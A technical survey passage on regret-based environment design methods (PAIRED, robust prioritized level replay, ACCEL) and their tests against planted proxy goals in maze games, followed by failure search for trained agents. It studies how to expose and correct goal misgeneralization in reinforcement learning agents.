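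Random generation is much less effective when a proxy can be detected only in levels with a particular structure. Suppose the corner habit hurts the mouse's performance only if 10 particular squares are walls and 10 others are free. With the 25% wall probability, this happens in about 1 of every 19 million mazes. Dennis and colleagues similarly note that blocks placed at random in ordinary mazes rarely line up into walls. Rare combinations get harder to find as the number of parameters grows.

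An advantage of random draws is that a tester can bound the failure rate even when the search finds no failures. If a tester scores 30,000 independent levels and none fail, the tester can be 95% confident that failures make up less than about 1 in 10,000 of the generator's levels. An adaptive search does not provide this bound, because its levels are not a random sample. The bound applies only to that generator, and deployment may produce a very different mix of levels.

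### PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues replaced the random generator with a neural network that learns to build levels. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains this network alongside two agents. The protagonist is the agent the developer wants to use, and the antagonist provides an estimate of how well an agent could do in each level.

1. The designer network builds a level one object at a time. In the maze experiments it places the agent first, then the target, then one wall block per step. At each step it receives a map of the unfinished level, the step number and a random vector, which allows it to build different levels in different rounds.
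2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the finished level several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The designer and the antagonist are rewarded for a larger gap, and the protagonist for a smaller one.
5. The next round begins with a new level.

An unsolvable maze gives the designer no reward, because both agents score zero. To produce a large gap between their scores, the designer needs a level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. If agents score higher for solving a level faster, the easiest such level gives the largest gap. Training therefore tends to start with simple levels and move to harder ones as the protagonist improves.

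Suppose the protagonist is a mouse that always runs to the corner, while the antagonist has learned to find the cheese. If the designer builds the bypass level, with the cheese three steps away, the antagonist earns 0.81 and the protagonist earns nothing. The designer's reward is that gap, so training makes it more likely to build similar mazes. The designer can build them even if the usual generator never moves the cheese, because it can place the cheese on any square. It can also learn to build structures that random placement would almost never produce.

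PAIRED fails when the antagonist has the same weakness as the protagonist. If both mice run to the corner in the maze above, both earn nothing, so the estimated regret is zero although the true regret is 0.81. Training may not correct this. Suppose the designer always puts the cheese in the corner and both agents would go there in any maze. The three are then in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Moving the cheese would not help the designer, because both agents would miss it. The antagonist would gain nothing by learning to look elsewhere, because the cheese is always in the corner, and the protagonist already does as well as it can on the levels it is given.

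The guarantee for PAIRED rules out this case by assumption. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimises its worst-case regret at an equilibrium if the designer and the antagonist are also playing the best *joint* response to it. In this case they are not, because they could do better together if the designer moved the cheese and the antagonist went to find it. Without the assumption, the protagonist is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the antagonist in every level, which is also true of two mice with the same proxy goal. In practice, the two agents' random exploration could break the tie, but this is not guaranteed.

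The designer is also hard to train. A maze with 25 wall blocks takes 27 placements, and the reward comes only after both agents have played it, so the algorithm has to work out which placements were responsible for the reward. The designer is slow to respond to changes in the protagonist because it learns only through gradual updates to its weights. The method also trains three networks to produce one useful agent.

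In another failure, from the racing experiments of Jiang and colleagues, the designer learned to make tracks that happened to suit the antagonist better than the protagonist. The tracks became simpler over time, and the protagonist ended up driving badly even on easy ones. A gap between two agents can come from an accidental difference in their driving, so widening it does not necessarily produce levels informative about the protagonist.

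### Robust prioritized level replay

Prioritized level replay selects from random levels instead of using a designer network. The original version trained the agent on both new and stored levels, and scored each level by the average size of the critic's prediction errors. The robust version by Jiang and colleagues scores levels by estimated regret and trains the agent only on stored levels.

The algorithm starts with an untrained agent and an empty buffer that can hold a fixed number of levels, for example 4,096. It then repeats the following steps.

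1. It decides at random, with a fixed probability, whether to explore or to replay.
2. To explore, it draws a level from the generator and lets the agent play it without updating the agent. It estimates the regret and stores the level if there is room or if the score beats the lowest one in the buffer, which it then removes.
3. To replay, it picks a stored level, lets the agent play it, trains the agent on the result and updates the level's score.

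*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) describes a method that chooses stored levels using two weights, one favouring levels with high estimated regret and the other favouring levels whose estimates are old. Old estimates need checking because the agent has changed since they were made, so a level that once exposed a bad habit may no longer do so.

There is a theoretical reason to discard the experience from new levels. If the agent also trained on random levels, it could improve its average performance on them but increase its worst-case regret. Jiang and colleagues show that, at equilibrium, this increase is at most 2(1 − p) when returns lie between 0 and 1, where p is the share of training that uses regret-maximising levels. At p = 0.9, the worst-case regret could be up to 0.2 above the minimum. At p = 0.5, the bound is 1, which is the largest regret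 possible, so it guarantees nothing. Training only on replayed levels reduces the bound to 0. The result assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, which Jiang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee.

Replay makes a large difference when distinguishing levels are rare. In the settings of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, robust prioritized level replay drew about two batches of new levels for every batch it trained on, so a run of 200 million training steps would draw about 3.1 million new levels. If α is 0.0001, about 310 of them would come from the random-cheese generator. If all 310 scored highly enough to be kept at once, they would fill about 7.6% of the buffer, compared with 0.01% of the random draws. Each could also be replayed many times. This calculation leaves out the agent's progress, which would lower the regret of some stored levels and push them out of the buffer.

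The method responds faster than PAIRED because it can reuse a stored level as soon as the agent's weakness reappears, while a designer network would have to learn to build that level again. It also doesn't need a second agent, although a poor regret estimate can still cause the search to discard the right level. However, it takes extra time to score levels that are never used for training. In the two cheese games, domain randomization took about 40 minutes per run on one A100 graphics processor, and the replay method took about 80 minutes for the same number of training steps.

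Jiang and colleagues suggest that random search succeeds in such large spaces because regret may depend on only a few of the parameters. The corner-running mouse fits this description. Most of the 169 squares can be walls or free without much effect on whether it misses the cheese, which depends mainly on where the cheese is. A generator that varies the cheese's position even occasionally will produce useful levels. If the proxy affected behavior only in an unusual combination of walls, there would be little reason to expect random search to do as well.

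The method cannot store a level that the generator never draws. When α is exactly zero, every maze in the buffer has the cheese in the corner, regardless of the score or the length of the search. Jiang and colleagues describe replay methods as completely dependent on the quality of the proposed levels. They also replaced the random generator with PAIRED's designer network and gave each of the two agents its own buffer. On the Formula One circuits, this combination, called REPAIRED, beat PAIRED but did worse than plain domain randomization.

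### ACCEL

ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels) keeps the buffer and adds a way to produce new levels from stored ones. Parker-Holder and colleagues borrowed the idea from evolutionary search, in which small random changes and selection gradually build structures that would be very unlikely to appear in one draw. The program first fills part of the buffer with levels from the generator, then repeats these steps.

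1. It decides at random whether to draw a new level or replay a stored one.
2. If it draws a new level, it scores the agent there without training and keeps the level if the score is high enough.
3. If it replays a level, it trains the agent there and then makes a copy with a few random changes.
4. It lets the agent play the edited copy without training, scores both the original and the copy, and keeps each one only if its score is high enough.

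In the maze experiments, the generator produced only empty rooms, and each copy received five edits. An edit could add a wall block, remove one or move the target. If a new block landed on the target or on the agent's starting square, the program moved that object to a random place. For the walker, an edit raised or lowered one parameter, such as the height of the stumps, by a fixed amount.

ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret. If so, searching near one high-regret level can uncover many others. Robust prioritized level replay finds these levels only when the generator produces each one independently.

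Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one family of mazes through 63 generations of edits. They tested agents saved at four stages of training on mazes from different generations. All four agents could solve the maze from generation 27, but only the two most-trained agents did well on the one from generation 63. The mazes had become harder as the agent improved, although the program had no explicit rule for increasing difficulty.

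The edits seem to account for much of the benefit. In one comparison, agents trained with random edits solved 79% of the test mazes on average, compared with 58% when every edited copy was replaced with a new random level. Agents trained with a learned editor, a network trained to produce copies with higher estimated regret, solved 74%. With five training runs per version, the difference between 74% and 79% is about as large as chance would explain, but there is no sign that the learned editor did better than random edits.

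Scoring the extra copies adds a little computation. In the main maze experiment, ACCEL used 369 million environment steps, compared with 327 million for robust prioritized level replay with the same number of agent updates. Each run needed one graphics processor. In the cheese mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ACCEL runs took about 80 minutes, as did runs with replay alone.

#### One maze through three rounds

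A small example shows how edits can turn an ordinary maze into one that exposes a proxy goal. The mouse starts in the bottom-right square and always goes left along the bottom row, then up the left-hand column to the top-left corner. If it finds no cheese there, it stays until the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9, and each round makes two edits instead of ACCEL's five. The example uses exact regret and assumes training has not yet changed this behavior. M is the mouse, C is the cheese and # is a wall.

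```
 start         round 1       round 2       round 3

 C . . .       . . . C       . . . C       . . # C
 . . . .       . . . .       . # . .       . # . #
 . . . .       . . . #       . . . .       . . . .
 . . . M       . . . M       . . . M       . . . M
```

The starting maze is in the buffer because the program filled part of the buffer with generated levels. The cheese is six steps away, and the mouse earns the best possible return of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the regret is zero.

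In round 1, the edits happen to move the cheese to the top-right corner and put a wall above the mouse. The shortest route to the cheese now takes five steps, and the best return is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. The mouse goes to the empty corner and earns nothing, so its regret is 0.66, and the program keeps the maze.

In round 2, the program edits the maze from round 1. It removes the wall above the mouse and adds one in the middle, where it affects neither route. The cheese is now three steps away, so the regret rises to 0.81. The program keeps this maze too, and gives it priority over its parent. A discount factor below 1 steers the search towards mazes in which the mouse ignores cheese near its starting position, and these are usually easy for a person to interpret.

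In round 3, the edits add the two walls that seal off the cheese, so the best return and the regret both drop to zero. The program discards this copy but keeps the maze from round 2 in the buffer, and later edits to that maze may produce better copies.

The example also shows where the assumption of similar regret fails. Moving the cheese raised the regret from zero to 0.66 in a single round, and two walls later brought it back to zero. Before the first move, every maze with the cheese in the corner had a regret of zero, so the scores gave ACCEL no reason to move the cheese, and it did so by chance. Once ACCEL had a distinguishing maze, most small changes preserved the mouse's mistake, so the search could improve on that maze. If ACCEL had estimated regret from the mouse's own best return, it could have missed the maze found in round 1.

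#### What the edits leave out

If the edits in the example could change only the walls and the mouse's starting position, the cheese would still be in the corner after a thousand rounds. ACCEL would produce many different mazes, but none would be distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this kind of edit in their main experiments, applying 12 to each copy. The edits could produce more mazes with moved cheese from an existing one, but the first had to come from the generator, so at α = 0 ACCEL had the same limit as replay alone. The researchers also tried edits that can move the cheese.

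A designer who uses ACCEL has to check whether a feature is in the parameter space, whether the generator varies it, and whether the edits can change it. The method can work if only the generator or only the edits change the feature, but if neither does, the feature is effectively fixed.

Another limitation is that many stored levels can descend from a few ancestors. In a small grid game with lava, Parker-Holder and colleagues measured what share of the highest-regret levels descended from ten starting levels. The share was much larger with a buffer of 4,000 levels and no new random draws than with a buffer of 10,000 and 10% new draws. The agent trained on the less varied buffer also did worse in tests. Someone looking for proxy goals may therefore collect a hundred high-regret levels that are all versions of one discovery. The researchers did not try to encourage variety directly, but they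 expect that larger parameter spaces will require doing so.

### Transfer results and later methods

The original papers evaluated these methods by how well the agents did in new levels. The table shows how often agents reached the target in two human-designed mazes, and the average success rate across 12 kinds of test maze.

| Training method | Labyrinth, Dennis and colleagues | Maze, Dennis and colleagues | Labyrinth, Parker-Holder and colleagues | Maze, Parker-Holder and colleagues | Average of 12, Parker-Holder and colleagues |
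|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% | 45% | 43% | 62% |
| Return-minimising designer | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% | 45% | 2% | 39% |
| Robust prioritized level replay | – | – | 55% | 54% | 71% |
| ACCEL, starting from empty rooms | – | – | 86% | 72% | 90% |

PAIRED beat domain randomization by a wide margin in 2020 but lost to it by a wide margin in 2022. Among other differences between the experiments, the 2022 version of domain randomization varied the number of wall blocks between 0 and 60, and PAIRED agents trained for 250 million steps instead of the original 3 billion. The reversal suggests that a carefully chosen random generator is a much stronger competitor than it appeared in the first comparison. Jiang and colleagues also found that 250 million steps of either version of prioritized level replay produced better agents than 3 billion steps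 of PAIRED, so PAIRED's shorter training does not explain replay's advantage.

On the Formula One circuits, robust prioritized level replay clearly outperformed the original version, although it trained on half as much of the collected experience and made half as many updates. ACCEL's advantage was largest in the more demanding tasks. After training on 15×15 mazes, its agents solved 51×51 mazes 53% of the time, compared with 25% for agents trained with replay alone. On the eight-parameter walker task, ACCEL reached almost 75% of the best performance, nearly three times as much as replay. But no method succeeded more than 8% of the time in 101×101 mazes.

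These results are evidence that the methods find difficult levels and train more capable agents. They are weak evidence about proxy goals, because the target was in many places across the training mazes, so an agent could not do well by going to one fixed position. The researchers were also not looking for agents that had learned to go to a fixed position.

Much of the later work kept these ways of producing levels and changed how the program scores or selects them. For example, the learnability method of Rutherford and colleagues still starts with thousands of random levels, and the rounds proposed by Beukman and colleagues change which levels the designer may choose. Work on learned designers has also continued, and *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) addresses the instability of their training. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues still chose robust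 prioritized level replay and ACCEL for their tests.

Learned models could also make the space of levels much larger. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest making edits inside a generative model, a network that turns a list of numbers into a complete level. A small change to the numbers could then alter many features at once. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention generative environment models and world models, which learn to predict how an environment responds to actions, as possible places to train. Such models could vary features that nobody had listed as parameters, but only within the range of what they had learned to produce. The search would also need a reliable way to calculate the intended reward in the generated levels.

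## Tests of regret-based search against known proxy goals

The transfer experiments measured how capable the agents became, but they were not designed to make agents learn a wrong goal. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games in which they knew the proxy goal in advance. They made the levels that expose it rare and checked whether regret-based training still produced agents with the intended goal. They also proved two theorems about when regret-based training should do so.

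### Why average return permits a proxy and regret does not

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 for both goals, that a share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, and that training stops at some policy within ε of the best average return. By the first theorem, if α ≤ ε, at least one policy meets this standard in training, earns the highest possible *proxy* return in deployment, and falls more than β × C short of the best intended return there. As before, β is the share of distinguishing levels in deployment.

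The proof constructs this policy level by level. In every C-distinguishing level, the policy follows a proxy-optimal behaviour that falls more than C short of the best intended return, which exists by the definition of such a level. In every other level, it follows any proxy-optimal behaviour. These choices form a single policy because an agent that sees the whole level can behave differently in each one. As in the earlier calculation, the policy's average loss is at most α in training, which is within ε, and more than βC in deployment.

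The same arithmetic also shows when ordinary training is safe. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the average, so a policy whose average return is within ε of the best can lose at most ε/α on them. If ε is 0.01 and α is 0.1, the loss is at most 0.1. If α is 0.001, the bound is 10, which is too loose to be useful when returns never exceed 1.

The second theorem is the guarantee for regret described earlier: a policy within ε of the lowest worst-case regret loses at most ε in deployment. Its proof comes down to two inequalities, where G is regret and Λ stands for any mix of levels:

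G(π, deployment) ≤ max G(π, Λ) ≤ 0 + ε

The first inequality holds because the maximum is taken over a set of mixes that includes deployment. The second holds because the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero when the agent sees the level. Neither step involves the proxy goal, so training could succeed completely without anyone learning which proxies it had ruled out.

Both theorems use the same ε, but the worst-case regret standard is harder to meet than the average-return standard. A mouse can come within 0.01 of the best average return while ignoring the cheese in 1% of its mazes. To bring its worst-case regret below 0.01, it has to do well in every maze in the space. The regret objective removes the need to guess the right training mix, but it requires much more of the search and the training algorithm. Only experiments can show how well current methods meet those requirements.

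### Three assumptions behind the guarantee

The first inequality fails if deployment contains levels outside the space that the search covers. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) makes a comparable assumption for prediction from data, namely that the test data are a reweighting of the training data, with weights drawn from a known family. No reweighting can give weight to a case that never occurs in training. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a different kind of method, such as having the agent detect unfamiliar situations and accept a penalty to ask an expert.

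The reward function must also be right in the distinguishing levels. This is easy in a grid game, where the program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. It is harder when the reward is itself a learned model. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret. But it also shows that for any fixed error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error still leads to a policy with high regret. The main cause is that the agent's behaviour shifts as it trains on the learned reward. Similar problems remain even with the regularisation that developers commonly use when training on human feedback.

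Regret-based search could make such errors more harmful because, by design, it moves training towards unusual levels. If a reward model gives too much reward for some action in an unusual level, an agent that behaves well there appears to have high regret. The search then stores the level, and training pushes the agent towards that action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels and seek safe behaviour despite that uncertainty.

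The second inequality depends on the third assumption, that the agent sees the whole level. This held in all three games because the agent received a complete map at every step. The tests therefore did not cover the weaker guarantee that applies when part of the level is hidden, or the successive rounds that Beukman and colleagues propose for such cases.

### The games and the training runs

All three games take place in 13×13 mazes, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps. They are simplified versions of games that Langosco and colleagues used in 2022.

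| Game | Intended goal | Planted proxy | Usual training level | Rare training level | Training steps | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on a random free square | 200 million | 8 |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed independently | 200 million | 3 |
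| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 400 million | 5 |

In the dish game, the episode ends when the mouse touches either the cheese or the dish, so a mouse that goes to a dish placed away from the cheese misses the cheese. The two goals differ only in how the agent sees the objects. Its input is a stack of grids marking where things are, with one grid for the cheese and six identical grids for the dish. The experimenters added the extra dish grids to bias learning towards the dish and produce clearer failures.

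In keys and chests, it is harder to classify levels by whether they penalise the proxy. Opening a chest uses up one key, and the episode ends when the number of opened chests equals the number of keys or the number of chests, whichever is smaller. An agent that overvalues keys makes long detours for keys it will never use. With a discount factor of 0.999, a delay of 70 steps reduces a chest's reward by only about 7%, but the agent can lose the whole reward if the detour takes it past the 128-step limit. Some layouts with ten keys barely penalise the proxy, for instance when the keys lie on the best route through the chests. The experimenters therefore classified levels by the number of keys and chests and accepted some errors.

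The experimenters compared domain randomization with four other training set-ups. These combined either robust prioritized level replay or ACCEL with either *exact* regret from a solver or a *sample-based* estimate, which relies on the agent's own highest return in the level. The experimenters set α to values from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as reference points, and gave every set-up the same number of training steps within each game.

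After training, each agent played 256 levels from the generator of rare levels. A few of these were unsolvable, so the average return of the agents trained only on levels from this generator (α = 1) indicates the highest one could expect.

### How rare the distinguishing levels could be

Domain randomization produced agents that pursued the planted proxy unless levels that distinguish it from the intended goal were fairly common. These levels had to make up about 10% of training in the corner game and in keys and chests, while 1% was enough in the dish game. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% already helped a great deal in CoinRun, but they tested nothing between zero and 2%, so their result showed little about how much the necessary share could vary between games.

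In the corner result at α = 1%, the agents still misgeneralized after encountering about 15,600 mazes from the random-cheese generator. This figure is based on the earlier estimate of 1.56 million levels per run.

All four regret-based set-ups avoided the proxy in the corner game at α = 1%, and some did so at much lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did best, avoiding the proxy in all three games at every positive α tested, including one level in 100,000. By the same count, its generator would supply about 16 random-cheese mazes at that share over a full run in the corner game. The buffer and the edits turned those few mazes into enough training to change what the agent pursued.

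Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked that this was the mechanism by recording which levels the agents trained on. In every case except keys and chests with the sample-based estimate, the regret-based methods selected distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them. The failing agents also still did well on the usual levels, which is evidence that a general lack of skill did not cause their failures.

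The theorem on regret places no condition on α, but the methods' results depended on it. The share of distinguishing levels in training fell as α fell, and each method had a value of α below which its agents learned the proxy. This is to be expected of a search that has to find its first distinguishing level by chance. Replay with the sample-based estimate was generally the weakest of the regret-based methods, and a more flexible search or a more accurate score improved performance.

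The strongest results also depend on computing regret exactly, which *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* notes is intractable in complex environments. The runs that estimate regret from samples are closer to current practice.

#### Longer training

Regret-based methods spend extra simulation on scoring levels, so domain randomization might simply need more experience. To test this, the experimenters extended its training from 200 million to 1,500 million steps in the dish game, where it had done best.

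At α = 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish during training. This fits the theorem on average return, because longer training should reduce ε. The gains diminished at lower values of α. Even after 1,500 million steps, domain randomization did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

Extra simulation does not explain this advantage. Replay and ACCEL each scored about two extra batches of levels for every batch they trained on, so they used roughly 600 million steps in total, well under half the number in the extended domain randomization run. The comparison covers one game with three runs per setting, so it provides little evidence of how large the advantage would be elsewhere.

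### A search misled by its own score

In keys and chests, ACCEL with the sample-based estimate did worse than domain randomization, which involves no search.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute the failure to the regret estimate. The estimate relies on an agent earning a high return by accident, which rarely happens in this game because distinguishing levels have only three chests. If we ignore discounting, an invented pair of levels shows the effect.

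- A usual level has 3 keys and 10 chests. The agent opens two chests on average, but once happened to open three. Its estimated regret is 1, and its true regret is also 1.
- A distinguishing level has 10 keys and 3 chests. The agent gathers keys until time is nearly up and opens one chest in every episode. Its estimated regret is 0, but its true regret is 2.

The search keeps the usual level and discards the one that exposes the proxy. ACCEL then makes edited copies of the level it kept, which have the same numbers of keys and chests. The ability to edit levels appears to have been a disadvantage here, because it led the search further from levels that expose the proxy than replay alone did. Letting the edits occasionally change the numbers of keys and chests did not help.

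The same estimate worked much better in the two cheese games, and the discount factor probably explains part of the difference. At 0.999, a mouse that reaches the cheese by accident on its hundredth step earns about 0.91, while one that goes straight there in three steps earns about 0.998, so a single accident reveals most of the regret. In keys and chests, the agent would need several lucky events in the same episode.

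In keys and chests, the more flexible search did more harm because it optimised a biased score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect regret-based training to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable system should also be better at finding or constructing rare levels with high regret. But a stronger search would help only if the regret estimates improved with it, and the researchers call for better estimates.

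### Blind spots in the trained agents

A mistake that occurs in only a few of 256 random mazes can go unnoticed in the average. To look for such mistakes in the corner game, the experimenters made 122 mazes with the same walls and starting position, each with the cheese on a different square. They took one agent from each setting and mapped its return by cheese position.

With a higher α or a more advanced method, the agents generally handled more of the positions. But some maps had blind spots, meaning isolated cheese positions where an agent did badly although it did well elsewhere. Failing on one of 122 squares would lower an agent's average return by at most 0.8%, too little to notice in a summary of performance.

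A blind spot is a level with high regret, so an agent with one has not met the standard in the theorem on regret. Either the search missed those positions or the agent did not train on them enough. The maps come from one layout and one run per setting, so they cannot show how common blind spots are. They also do not establish that the agent pursues the corner when it fails, since it might just get lost.

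### What happens when the edits change

In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits preserved the feature that separated distinguishing levels from the others. The experimenters compared this editing rule with three alternatives, which the table describes for the corner game.

| Edit rule | Where the cheese goes in an edited copy | Consequence when α is small |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving (main experiments) | It stays where it was | Copies of a moved-cheese maze keep the moved cheese, but edits cannot create the first one |
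| Constant | To a random square with probability α, otherwise to the corner | Nearly every copy of a moved-cheese maze has the cheese back in the corner |
| Binomial | About 35% of copies use the preserving rule, and the rest behave much like the constant rule | Some copies keep the moved cheese |
| Unrestricted | Always to a random square | Nearly every copy has moved cheese |

The constant rule did worse than the preserving rule, even though it can create distinguishing levels from ordinary ones. At α = 0.001, it does so in about one of every thousand copies, but it also makes about 999 of every thousand copies of a distinguishing level ordinary. The binomial rule performed between the two. In these games, preserving distinguishing levels when copying them seems to have mattered more than occasionally creating new ones.

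With the unrestricted rule, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even at α = 0, under both regret estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that unrestricted edits can prevent goal misgeneralization even when the generator never supplies a distinguishing level.

The result is weaker evidence that the method searches well, though, because the unrestricted rule moves the cheese in every copy and so left the search almost nothing to find. The experimenters included this rule as a reference point and expected it to perform about as well as training with α = 1. A harder test would let the edits change hundreds of features, only one of which exposes the proxy. The experiments did not include such a test.

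### Moving the cheese only a little

In another variation on the corner game, the rare training levels placed the cheese only within a square region around the top-left corner. The region's width c ranged from a few squares to most of the maze. The test levels still placed the cheese anywhere in the maze. The share of rare levels varied from 0.03% to 1%, and the experimenters used only the sample-based estimate.

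Domain randomization did badly at every width. The regret-based methods raised the share of levels from the restricted region, and in some cases this was enough for the agent to find cheese throughout the maze.

The theorem does not cover these successes. A replay method cannot train on a maze that its generator never draws, such as one with the cheese at the far end, so the agent must have extended what it learned near the corner to the rest of the maze. It could as easily have learned a new proxy, such as searching the region around the corner, which fits all the restricted levels. Finding some levels that expose a proxy does not guarantee that training on them will leave the agent with only the intended goal. Most settings had a single run, and only the 0.3% share had three, so the differences between widths and methods are tentative.

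### Making the proxy easier to see

The experimenters used the dish game to test more directly what makes a proxy attractive. They varied the number of identical grids that mark the dish from 1 to 24, with three runs per setting, and kept a single grid for the cheese.

With one grid for each object, all the methods resisted the proxy to some extent, including domain randomization at small α. Extra grids made domain randomization much more likely to produce agents that went for the dish. The number of grids had little effect on how well the regret-based methods performed or on the factor by which they increased the share of distinguishing levels.

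The shares at which domain randomization failed therefore depend on how prominent the proxy is to the network. The 1% figure for the dish game comes from a version with six grids for the dish, which the experimenters chose because it made the problem clearer. In a real task, nobody would know how prominent the proxy is, so it would be unwise to treat 1% or 10% as a safe amount of variation.

The steady increase in distinguishing levels is encouraging for the search. Regret measures how much return the agent loses, so a prominent proxy should be no harder to detect than a subtle one if the agent follows both with equal consistency. The experimenters suspect that prominence affects how the agent responds to the levels rather than whether the search finds them.

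### What the experimenters knew in advance

The experiments confirmed that regret-based search can find and multiply the levels that expose a proxy goal without anyone specifying the proxy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues planted the proxies and built the level generators themselves. One generator produced the usual levels, and the other varied only the feature that separated the proxy from the intended goal. In the corner game, for example, the only unusual mazes were those with randomly placed cheese. A larger environment would contain many unusual levels in which an agent fails for unrelated reasons, and these would also compete for places in the buffer. The three games have little of this competition, so they probably make the search look easier than it would be in practice.

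The search also produced only a buffer of up to 4,096 levels and an agent trained on them, with no description of the proxy goal. The experimenters could count the distinguishing levels because they had a rule for recognising them, such as checking whether the cheese was away from the corner. Someone who knew nothing about the proxy would have to look through the stored mazes and work out what they had in common. Because the agent trained on the levels as the search found them, a successful run also corrected the fault, leaving no corner-running mouse to examine at the end.

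### Later work

No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026, so the evidence with known proxies comes only from one team's experiments in three small games. No one has yet reported the same comparison in a game with richer observations or hidden information.

Later work has instead tried to fix the weaknesses these experiments exposed. Besides the new regret score described earlier, Mead and colleagues propose Dynamic Environment Generation, a way to train level-building networks. It gives the network more frequent feedback, which makes it easier to work out which of its choices made a level difficult. In their experiments, this method combined with the new score consistently outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments. An obvious next step is to run the same methods on keys and chests, where the sample-based estimate failed.

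## Searching for failures of an agent whose training is finished

Once training is over, the agent stops changing, so the search finds levels where the agent fails but no longer corrects the faults it exposes. If it finds a maze where the mouse runs past the cheese, the mouse will still make that mistake afterwards, and someone has to decide what to do about it. The advantage is that the faulty agent is still available to examine.

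When the policy is fixed, every result stays valid, so a tester can build up a record of levels and outcomes. In prioritized level replay, by contrast, the score of a stored level goes out of date as the agent learns. The tester's main constraint is the number of episodes, because running the agent usually takes the most resources, especially if the agent drives a physical car with a human test driver on board.

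In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) define failure search as finding, in as few episodes as possible, a level on which the agent fails. If the agent fails with probability p, random testing needs 1/p episodes on average to find a failure. In their example, one accident outweighs the benefits to a company of 100 million miles of faultless driving, so the company would have to drive its car at least that far to be reasonably confident that it is good enough. Everett, Cobb and colleagues argue in *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents* that when the space of levels is large, average performance is too little evidence of how badly an agent can do.

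### Learning where to look from weaker agents

A program could learn to predict which levels are likely to make an agent fail, but it needs examples of failures. One of the agents that Uesato and colleagues tested, a simulated humanoid, failed about once in 110,000 episodes. Collecting enough failures to train a predictor would have taken more episodes than training the agent did. They instead used failures from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often.

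1. During training, the program records each level, whether the agent failed there, how far training had progressed and how much random noise it was adding to the agent's actions.
2. A neural network learns to predict the probability of failure from these records. The researchers left out the start of training, when the agent failed very often.
3. The program draws a batch of random levels (1,000 or 10,000, depending on the task) and the network predicts the chance of failure in each. This is much cheaper than running the agent.
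4. The agent plays the level with the highest prediction. If it succeeds, the program draws a new batch and tries again.

Drawing a new batch of levels each time protects the tester if the predictor is wrong about which level is most dangerous. If the predictor were perfect, the fastest way to find a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly on the level it ranked most dangerous.

Uesato and colleagues tested five agents in each of two tasks. In Driving, a level is the shape of a race track, and the agent fails if it hits a wall. In Humanoid, a level is a starting pose, and the agent fails if it falls over. The table gives the expected number of episodes before the first failure, as the median over the five agents with the range in brackets.

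| Task | Random testing | Replaying training failures | Learned predictor | Median saving over random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | Same as random | 5 (3–11) | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) | 3,100 times |

The saving in time is smaller because the predictor takes time to train. In Humanoid, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a failure. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, so it was about 61 times faster overall. The humanoid agents had trained on fewer than 300,000 episodes, and random testing would need more than 300,000 for a 95% chance of finding even one failure. Someone who randomly tested an agent for as many episodes as it had trained on could therefore still conclude that it never falls.

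The third column shows a method that needs less computation. It reruns the agent on the levels where it failed during training, starting with the most recent. In Humanoid, this was often a large improvement over random testing. However, one of the five agents had learned to handle every level on the list but still failed on others, so the method had to fall back on random testing. In Driving, it fell back immediately because none of the few usable levels on the list still caused a failure.

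#### Estimating how often the agent fails

A guided search does not directly measure how common failures are, because it tests unusually dangerous levels. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, which gives a failure less weight the more likely the search was to test the level where it occurred.

Suppose that 99% of a generator's levels are ordinary, with a 0.01% chance of failure each, and the remaining 1% are dangerous, with a 4% chance. The program draws levels at random and accepts each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure, which is 0.01 for ordinary levels and 0.2 for dangerous ones. About 17% of the accepted levels are then dangerous. To correct for this, the program counts a failure in an ordinary level twenty times as much as a failure in a dangerous one, so the estimate on average equals the true failure rate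 of about 0.05%. Using the square root makes the estimate least noisy when the predictions are accurate.

This method needed 750 episodes in Driving to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 11,000. In Humanoid, it needed 15,000 episodes, while random testing needed 510,000. The estimate is correct on average even with a poor predictor, as long as the predictor never gives a score of zero to a level that can cause a failure. But if it gives some dangerous levels a very low score, a limited number of tests will usually miss them and the estimate will be too low.

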